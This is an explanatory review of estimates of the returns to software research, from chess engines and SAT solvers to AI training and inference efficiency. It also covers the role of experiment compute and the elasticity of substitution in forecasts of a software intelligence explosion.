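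The chess data provide clearer evidence than the American data that research effort matters (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted models with and without research effort to the first 80% of the observations and used them to predict the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as probable under the model with research effort, which they consider only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. Otherwise, the comparison would mainly have shown which model allowed for larger jumps.

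Tadepalli converts the standard error into a 95% confidence interval for r of 0.53 to 1.12. This interval accounts for random variation but not for the possibility that the number of tests measures effort poorly. A test of a minor adjustment counts as much as a test of a major new idea, and the neural-network research outside chess that made the 2020 jump possible is not counted.

### Estimates for other software

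For most other software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of progress over a decade or two, so they used Bayesian estimation. Besides two areas of machine learning, they studied SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject.

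| Field | Growth ratio | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| SAT solvers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.5 | 1.1 | 90% interval 0.2–3.1 |

The last two estimates each come from a single observation. Before seeing the data, Erdil and colleagues gave r a 90% probability of being between 0.03 and 37.5, so one observation narrowed the range considerably. It provided much less information about λ, whose 90% interval for SAT solvers still runs from 0.4 to 11.3.

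Going by the growth ratios, the number of authors grew by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, so the large difference in r comes mostly from the estimated speed of progress. For linear programming, efficiency rose ninefold in twenty years. The estimate for SAT solvers is less direct. Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with another study's finding that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. Progress on particular kinds of SAT problems was much faster or slower than this average.

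Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same research, gives more weight to the chess estimate because its data are the best.

### Which way the errors go

Research effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. If funders add researchers when a field looks promising, good prospects raise both effort and growth, and the estimate of λ is too high. If they add researchers when progress stalls, the estimate is too low. To correct for this in chess, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way. They found nothing suitable, so the chess estimate could be wrong in either direction.

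Leaving out an input can also raise or lower the estimate of r, depending on how fast the missing input grew. Suppose AI progress depends equally on research in companies, which grows by 1 log point a year, and research in universities, which grows by 0.2. Total effort grows by the average, 0.6, and if A also grows by 0.6, r is 1. Counting only the companies gives an r of 0.6, and counting only the universities gives 3. Ho and Whitfill think that estimates based only on AI companies may be too low because university research has probably grown more slowly. A count of researchers also leaves out computing power for experiments.

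Research results also take time to appear. A constant delay does not affect the growth ratio if growth is steady, because shifting a straight line sideways does not change its slope. If hiring has recently accelerated, the ratio is too low because new researchers count as effort before their results show up in A. If hiring has slowed, the ratio is too high. In a regression on monthly or yearly data, a delay usually makes the estimate of λ too small, because the extra effort and the resulting progress fall in different periods.

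Most datasets also begin long after research in the field did, and ignoring the earlier research makes the estimate of r too low. Suppose λ is 1 and a field did 1,000 researcher-years of work before records began, another 1,000 in the first recorded decade and 2,000 in the second. Total research then doubled in the second decade, from 2,000 to 4,000 researcher-years. If A also doubled, r is 1. Leaving out the work done before records began would make total research appear to triple, from 1,000 to 3,000, and give an r of 0.63. If A is known at three dates and we assume a value for λ, we can avoid this error by using the exact formula for cumulative research.

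Short series make the estimates erratic but don't push them in a particular direction. Since r is λ divided by β, its estimate can take almost any value when the estimate of β could be close to zero. The American data contain so little independent variation that they behave like a very short series. The standard error of r was 17.4 before Erdil and colleagues excluded the cases with a negative λ.

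Progress itself may be hard to measure. One study estimated that Chinese total factor productivity grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another, using different GDP figures, found growth of about zero. Combined with the same data on research effort, the first estimate would imply a substantial r and the second an r of about zero.

### The choice of unit

Like r, β depends on how progress is measured, because A has no natural unit. Suppose we replace A with another measure of progress, B, that equals A^k. The growth rate of B is k times that of A, and the production function becomes

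growth rate of B = k · θ · E^λ · B^(−β/k)

If measured growth in efficiency is multiplied by a constant k, λ stays the same, β is divided by k, and r is multiplied by k. The chess estimate therefore depends on the conversion from Elo points to computing time. If doubling the computing time added 139 points instead of 99, the same history of ratings would imply slower growth in efficiency. β would rise from 0.48 to 0.67, and r would fall from 0.83 to 0.59.

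Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. This rules out using the Elo rating itself as A, because steady growth in efficiency adds a constant number of points each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the rating. The criterion does not determine k, because if A grows exponentially, so do its square and its square root.

The best unit depends on the question. To predict how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips, a forecaster needs to know how quickly the computing power needed to run them on a given task is falling. Epoch AI cautions that two common measures of machine learning progress, the computing power needed to train a system and the amount of experience it needs to learn a task, do not match this quantity exactly.

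## How much AI progress has each doubling of researchers bought?

Most published central estimates of r for AI research lie between 1 and 2, so each doubling of research effort has produced one to two doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure progress. For the same growth in staff, the available measures of algorithmic efficiency give values of r from 0.1 to 2.7.

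### How fast the workforce grew

Staff numbers at the companies that train the most advanced AI systems grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3-fold, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Smaller companies sometimes grew faster. In 2023, Anthropic went from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770, The Information reported. Tadepalli uses 0.86 log points, the average of the OpenAI figure and a similar one for AI companies in general. At that rate, a workforce doubles about every ten months.

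Staff growth may have slowed since. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees (People Matters, *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026*, 2026) to 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Semafor, *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year*, 2026). That would be an increase of 78% over the year, or 0.58 log points. Dividing the same rate of progress by 0.58 instead of 0.86 would raise r by about half. But progress takes time to respond to slower hiring, so the growth ratio is too high until it does.

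Many of these employees do no research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs were the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that research staff may be growing more slowly than total staff, although the number of openings can differ from the number of hires. If researchers fell from 60% to 40% of a company's employees over three years while total staff grew by 0.86 log points a year, the number of researchers would grow by only 0.73 log points a year. An r of 1.15 based on total staff would then rise to 1.37 when based on researchers alone.

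Staff counts are also hard to compare between companies. For Google, Epoch AI counts only the main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside that division.

Even a perfect count of one company's researchers would be the wrong measure of research effort if the company relies on ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers of a neural network), which owe much to computer vision research. If ideas spread freely, research effort should be counted across the whole field. Tadepalli puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the sector at about 23% a year, without naming a source. That is 0.21 log points, about a quarter of the rate at the leading companies, so using it would make r about four times as high. The rates may differ partly because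 a fast-growing company hires many people who already worked in AI, which adds to its headcount but not to the field's.

The narrower count could still be better. Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the major companies may be much less useful, because it is unclear whether those ideas work with as much computing power as the leading models require.

### How fast algorithms improved

Most studies of algorithmic efficiency look at pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Tadepalli collects two estimates of training efficiency, one for language models and one for image recognition.

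*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 0.99 log points a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 9 months for image recognition (interval 4 to 25 months), or 0.92 log points a year.

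The language-model study assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, acknowledges Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction in a 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI. The true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

Running a trained model, known as inference, also takes computing power, which limits how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. *The price of progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast inference efficiency improves from the prices of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. By this estimate, efficiency improved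 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

The correction matters because raw prices fell far faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the task and level of performance. Tadepalli attributes the difference to better hardware, changes in pricing, and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. But the corrected figure comes from only a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025.

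In his survey, Ho estimates much faster total progress in training efficiency, about tenfold a year (2.30 log points), with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the pretraining studies, this estimate includes post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho's figure is his personal judgement, based on several studies whose central estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year.

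Some of the fastest estimates in this literature come from very few models. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about one fifth of the training computing power. Extrapolating that comparison over a year gives a 244-million-fold improvement. Ho treats such results as outliers. He also makes a more cautious comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same computing power. The newer model's better results on a broad knowledge test imply progress of two- to fivefold a year.

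*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the much larger training runs of leading companies. The innovations it could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 0.80 log points a year. But a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other innovations raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, or 0.09 log points a year.

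### What the growth ratio gives

Dividing each rate by effort growth of 0.86 log points a year gives the following values of r. The ranges reflect only uncertainty in measured progress, based on 95% intervals in the first two rows, a 90% interval in the third and an 80% interval in the fourth.

| Measure of progress | Gain per year | Log points per year | r | Range of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.7–2.1 |
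| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.4–2.4 |
| Inference, from adjusted prices | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.5–2.2 |
| All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 | 0.8–4.5 |
| Retrained designs, all innovations | 2.2-fold | 0.80 | 0.93 | – |
| Retrained designs, scale-independent innovations only | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 | – |

The highest value is more than 25 times the lowest. By comparison, Tadepalli considers effort growth of 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year plausible, and that range would move the first row's r from 1.15 to at most 1.55 or at least 0.86. In his simulations of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing how fast research effort grew would remove 11%. The choice of effort measure has a comparable effect only if it counts the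 whole sector, which would raise the first row's r to 4.8.

The measures differ partly because they describe different things. A technique that halves the cost of training a model may not halve the cost of running it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how similar r is for the two kinds of efficiency, and that a proper measure would combine them. Tadepalli is somewhat reassured that the pretraining and inference rates, 0.99 and 1.17, are close. Both intervals are wide, though, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

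Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, large differences in yearly gains produce smaller differences in r. Ho expects r to rise several-fold if his estimate of tenfold progress a year replaces the usual threefold estimate, though it would only roughly double, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3.

### Why the published estimates differ

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for two areas of machine learning, in addition to their chess estimate of 0.83, using the same method and author counts as for SAT solvers. Their estimates were about 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and about 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. As Epoch AI explains, the reinforcement learning estimate is based on how much experience a system needs rather than how much computing power, so it is a poorer match for algorithmic efficiency.

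*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from these results and adds an estimate for algorithms outside AI. The efficiency of those algorithms typically improved by 28% a year while the American computing workforce grew by about 7% a year. This suggests an r of about 4, although Eth and Davidson consider the assumptions questionable.

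They then adjusted for progress that the efficiency studies miss. They thought post-training and techniques that let models think faster, which multiply the gains from better pretraining, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of chips stops growing.

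Davidson and Thomas Houlden made these adjustments more explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which starts from the computer vision estimate and changes it step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
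| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is close to the initial 1.4 only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first correction doubles r, on the assumption that using a twofold efficiency gain to train a better model is worth as much as running four times as many copies of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggested a somewhat lower value, and studies of human productivity suggested a higher one. Without this doubling, the calculation would give 0.6.

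The final step assumes that software can become about ten billion times as efficient (ten tenfold improvements) before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero as it does. Davidson and Houlden expected about three tenfold improvements by 2030, which would lower r by three tenths. They set the range at 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the median by three, so it reflects their judgement and is not a statistical interval.

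Ho and Whitfill made no such adjustments. They measured effort by the number of published papers, partly because more productive researchers publish more. This method gives an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Paper counts miss much of the work inside AI companies, where many people train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 log points and efficiency growth of 1.1, which gives 1.3. Including the company's growing computing budget in research effort lowers r to just under 1.

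Tadepalli wanted a value for inference efficiency, so he gave the inference estimate of 1.17 log points half the weight in his average. He divided the rest equally among the pretraining, image recognition and scale-independent estimates. The average is 0.92 log points a year, and dividing by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise r to 1.26. Tadepalli treats new capabilities separately, so this r excludes the large upward adjustments in the two Forethought reports.

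| Estimate | r | Range | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Authors of papers |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Mostly authors of papers |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Authors of papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Company staff |

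These estimates suggest that r is probably somewhat above 1, but they are far from independent. Both Forethought reports rely on the computer vision estimate by Erdil and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method, and Tadepalli took his staff growth figures partly from Ho and Whitfill. If the 8.4-month and 9-month halving times are wrong, most of the values in the table are wrong too.

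### Different periods and uneven progress

The growth ratio makes sense only if effort and progress are measured over the same period, and Tadepalli acknowledges that his are not. His staff figures start in late 2022, but three of his four measures of progress begin in 2012 and mostly cover the years before ChatGPT, when AI companies probably hired more slowly. If research effort grew by 0.5 log points a year between 2012 and 2023, the pretraining estimate would give an r of 2 instead of 1.15.

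Counting papers largely avoids this problem, because publication records go back as far as the efficiency data. This may partly explain why Ho and Whitfill's value for language models is higher than Tadepalli's. Inference efficiency is the only measure in Tadepalli's average that falls within the period of the staff data. It gives an r of 1.36, but the range is wide because the sample of models is small.

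Progress may also have sped up. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of progress but consider the evidence for it weak, partly because models trained to reason at length may have accelerated progress. If progress did speed up, the growth ratio underestimates r by the rate of change of ln g_A divided by β · g_E.

If the rate of progress rose from 1.0 to 2.3 log points a year over three years, ln g_A increased by 0.28 a year. With β equal to 1 and effort growing by 0.86 a year, the correction adds 0.3 to r. With β equal to 0.25, the value behind Davidson and Houlden's median, it adds 1.3. The correction could therefore be larger than the growth ratio was at the start of the period. Nobody has a good estimate of β for AI.

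This correction assumes that growth in human research effort explains the acceleration. If AI systems did some of the work, total effort grew faster than staff numbers, and the ratio overestimates r. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research over the period he studied. That assumption is less safe for newer data, since AI companies now report that their own systems speed up research.

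### Gains from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If training efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient to train. Ho thinks their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gap. He suspects most of the improvement came from better training data, as developers replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with examples generated by other models.

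Better data counts as progress, and researchers can take credit for the methods that produce it, but the people who write and check the data often work for outside suppliers. Ho notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Epoch AI's staff counts leave out part-time data contractors, so they miss some of this effort. If data work grew by 1.2 log points a year and contributed as much as a company's own staff, total effort would have grown by 1.03 log points a year instead of 0.86. The r for pretraining would then fall from 1.15 to 0.96.

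Some data improvements also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, imitated BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities, with only 3% of the computing power used to train BERT. Ignoring the computing power used to train BERT would make this look like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it does not by itself let the developer build a model better than the original.

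Distillation cannot explain all of the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Developers may also choose data that improves test scores more than practical usefulness. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models have also improved somewhat beyond the tests.

### Gains from larger training runs

The retraining experiments suggest that rising computing power explains a large part of measured progress. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained a modern Transformer and an LSTM with 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 3 × 10^16 operations, it was 26 times as efficient. Increasing computing power thirtyfold therefore made the Transformer's efficiency advantage about four times as large.

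Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If the Transformer's advantage kept widening at the pace seen in this experiment, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 0.63 log points a year without any further discoveries. Dividing that by staff growth of 0.86 would give an r of 0.7, even if the extra researchers had contributed nothing. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes, computing power and research labour grew together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other in historical data.

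Davidson and Houlden's calculation already corrects for growing hardware, but its correction is much smaller than the retraining experiments would imply. They compared two studies of image recognition. In Erdil and Besiroglu's study, efficiency doubled every 9 months, while in an older OpenAI study, which held performance fixed, it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiplied r by 9/16, which lowered it from 3 to 1.7. In the retraining experiments, scale-independent innovations account for only about a ninth of the growth rate. Applying that fraction instead would lower r from 3 to about 0.3.

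There are good reasons to doubt such a low value. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the 6,930-fold figure depends on extrapolating their results to about 10^23, a hundred thousand times as many. The experiments also covered a limited set of innovations and left out post-training. According to Ho, capabilities kept improving in the year before his survey even though the computing power used for training didn't grow much, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

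An r of 0.1 also excludes the gains from inventing the Transformer. A company with a large, fixed amount of computing power would have gained most of the Transformer's benefit by switching from an LSTM. The value of r at a fixed scale therefore depends on how many such inventions remain and how much research it takes to find them. Ho suspects that large gains are hard to find without more training computing power, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. However, he does not rule out that a much larger or more capable research workforce could find them.

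## Does the computing power used for experiments change the answer?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as time. AI companies bought more computing power as they hired more researchers, so an estimate of r based on staff alone includes progress that also required the extra chips. That estimate can overstate what extra researchers would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

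### How much computing power goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About 10% of this paid for final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

The $5 billion figure comes from press reports on documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs from each model's likely size, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. But even if those runs cost twice its estimate, about 80% of the spending would still have gone elsewhere.

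Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock exchange filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The experiments' share of the calculations performed is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending, because failed jobs and idle time between jobs make experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

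OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Computing power grew faster than spending because chips provided more computation per dollar.

Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas, but some research compute now runs AI systems that write code for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips used this way do the work of extra staff, so a measure of research effort should count them separately from those used for experiments.

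### Counting labour and compute together

Write L for research staff, K for experiment compute, and S_L and S_K for their shares of research spending, which add up to 1. The simplest way to combine the two inputs is

E = L^(S_L) · K^(S_K)

Research effort then grows at the weighted average of the two growth rates:

g_E = S_L · g_L + S_K · g_K

Spending shares can serve as weights if companies choose their inputs sensibly. Suppose a company spends $60 million on researchers and $40 million on experiment compute. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $0.6 million, and buying 1% more compute costs $0.4 million. If the company has found the best mix, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whichever input it buys, so the extra researchers add 1.5 times as much as the extra compute. If 1% more of both raises effort by 1%, researchers contribute 0.6 percentage points of that increase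 and compute contributes 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues add that when companies choose badly, the shares still reflect what the companies believe each input is worth.

If the company keeps hiring but its experiment compute stays fixed, g_K is zero and the long-run growth rate becomes

g_A = r · S_L · g_L

If r is 1.5 and the labour share is 0.6, r · S_L is 0.9, so each doubling of researchers produces 0.9 doublings of A instead of 1.5. The immediate effect of hiring also shrinks, because the exponent on the number of researchers falls from λ to λ · S_L. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by 37% instead of 68%.

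Compute can also change the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. They give compute a weight of 0.67, so effort grew by 1.15 log points a year, which gives an r just under 1. Multiplying this by a labour share of one third leaves about 0.3. A forecaster who ignored compute and divided progress by staff growth alone would have expected 1.3, four times as much. Ho and Whitfill note that dividing by three in the same way would put all their estimates below 1.

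If staff and compute grow equally fast, their weights in research effort don't affect r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, so effort tripled too. The weight on staff (the labour share) still matters for their r if the supply of chips stops growing.

Estimates of the labour share vary widely. Ho and Whitfill started from OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives a labour share of 41%. When they excluded staff who do no research, added pay in company shares and counted a broader range of research costs, their estimate fell to about 25%. If the compute figure were instead the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final training runs, the labour share would be only 13%, or 28% if salaries make up just 40% of total pay. With a labour share between 13% and 41%, an r of 1.5 falls to between 0.2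 and 0.6.

### Can researchers replace chips?

These calculations assume that labour keeps the same weight however many researchers share the chips. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more computing power per researcher. A more general formula for research effort is

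E = (S_L · L^ρ + S_K · K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L and K are multiples of their starting levels, and S_L and S_K are the starting shares. As σ approaches 1, this formula becomes the simpler one above. The table shows how much research effort rises when a company adds researchers but no chips, with a starting labour share of 0.6.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
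|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 times | 41 times | no limit |
| 1 | 4.0 times | 16 times | no limit |
| 0.7 | 3.0 times | 5.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers rises. Only the compute term remains, and it sets an upper limit on effort. In practice, researchers would have more ideas than the chips could test. They could choose their tests more carefully, but past some point their choices could hardly improve.

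Labour's weight changes as the number of researchers grows. With σ at 0.7, it falls from 0.6 to 0.36 after a tenfold increase and to 0.17 after a hundredfold increase. If r is 1.5, the 0.9 from the earlier example falls to 0.54 and then to 0.26. With σ at 2, labour's weight rises, and the 0.9 becomes 1.2 and then 1.4.

At the ceiling, effort can no longer rise, so progress slows without stopping, as in a hiring freeze.

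Economists have estimated σ for other industries from data on labour and capital. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI based on a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who put σ at 0.7 in American manufacturing. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, and a factory's need for machines is weak evidence about a researcher's need for experiments. Some models omit experiment compute, including that of Tadepalli, who notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour.

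### Two opposite estimates for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. If companies minimise their costs, then

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. Suppose that chips halve in price relative to wages. If companies respond by using twice as much computing power per employee, σ is 1. If they use four times as much, σ is 2, and if they change nothing, it is 0.

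The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook and include employees who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. For chip prices, they took the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024.

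With raw computing power as the input, they estimated a σ of 2.58. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. As chips became much cheaper relative to wages, companies increased their computing power per employee by an even larger proportion. This suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

But as models grow, experiments close to the size of the largest training runs need more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is research compute divided by training compute. This ratio is the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. The model doesn't permit a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero,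 additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

The same decisions can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of computing power halves, and a company uses eight times as much computing power per employee for research and eight times as much for its largest training run. Raw compute per employee rose eightfold when the price halved, so σ is 3. But a frontier-scale experiment now needs eight times the computing power at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, which implies a σ of 0.

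Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

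They describe the results as similar in all cases, but changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the first σ from above the dividing line of 1 to just below it, at 0.89.

Whitfill and Wu also give reasons to doubt each version. The data for raw compute are better, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The second version depends heavily on the assumption that the ratio stayed constant at one third. Any other constant ratio, such as nine to one, would give the same σ. But a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

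A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the companies' hiring. If researchers were useful only in fixed proportion to large experiments, and the number of those experiments stayed constant, a company would have had no reason to hire more researchers. Unless nearly all the new employees worked on something other than research, either the number of useful experiments grew or extra researchers could get more out of each one.

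Both versions assume that companies can hire staff and buy chips freely at market prices. If a company can absorb only a limited number of recruits each year, its computing power per employee may rise for reasons unrelated to wages. The data cover too few companies and years for the regression to separate such influences from the effect of wages. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper.

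### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, notes that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. The Transformer is a partial example because its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. Small runs alone would have greatly understated its value.

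But researchers who compared runs of different sizes could have seen the advantage growing and projected it further. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. If results from runs a thousandth the size of the largest carry over reliably, the computing power for one frontier-scale experiment is enough for a thousand useful smaller ones. This constant multiplier doesn't affect σ. But if researchers keep getting better at extrapolation, they can run more useful experiments on the same chips.

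According to Forethought, coding time tends to be the main constraint on small experiments, and researchers remove most bugs before they attempt larger runs. More or better researchers could therefore save computing power in other ways, by designing experiments more carefully, catching subtle errors and analysing results faster. It is uncertain how far many small experiments can replace a large one.

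Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs if researchers can still learn from models no more capable than before. But if they need to experiment near the frontier, each experiment takes as much computing power as before, because the company will also use the better algorithms to improve its largest models.

The need for large experiments can raise estimates of past researchers' productivity. If research compute and the largest training runs grew at the same rate, the number of frontier-scale experiments stayed constant, and only the growth in staff raised research effort. With σ equal to 1 and Ho and Whitfill's other figures, effort grew by 0.28 log points a year, so r would be 3.9. Multiplying r by the labour share of one third gives 1.3, the same as the simple ratio of progress to staff growth. On this view, past progress already reflects what a growing staff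 can do with a fixed number of frontier-scale experiments. Large experiments become a severe bottleneck only if σ is well below 1.

If companies had a fixed stock of chips, their largest training runs would eventually stop growing too. The number of frontier-scale experiments they could run would then level off instead of falling, and further progress would depend on how much more they could learn from each experiment.

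### Testing it directly

Ho and Whitfill think new experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of historical data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to measure how much progress depends on compute. If teams with four times the compute made progress 2.5 times as fast as otherwise similar teams, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, λ · S_K, would be about 0.66.

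Estimating σ as well would require varying staff and compute together, possibly with AI systems in place of human staff to reduce the cost, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Their proposed survey would also help, because research managers would estimate the gains from doubling the researchers, the compute, or both. Suppose the managers expect a 1.2-fold gain from doubling either input alone. If σ is 1, the gains multiply, so doubling both should give a 1.44-fold gain. An answer of 1.7 would point to a σ below 1, because doubling either input would bring a larger proportional gain when the other doubled too.

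Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in larger ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this in their retraining experiments, but with far less computing power than the largest training runs use. A test at full scale would cost as much as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

Ho and Whitfill also propose changing algorithms and training data separately to measure how much progress came from better data. If data explains most of it, they would consider rapid progress from software alone less likely. But they point out that AI systems could also improve data, for example by filtering it or building environments in which other models practise tasks.

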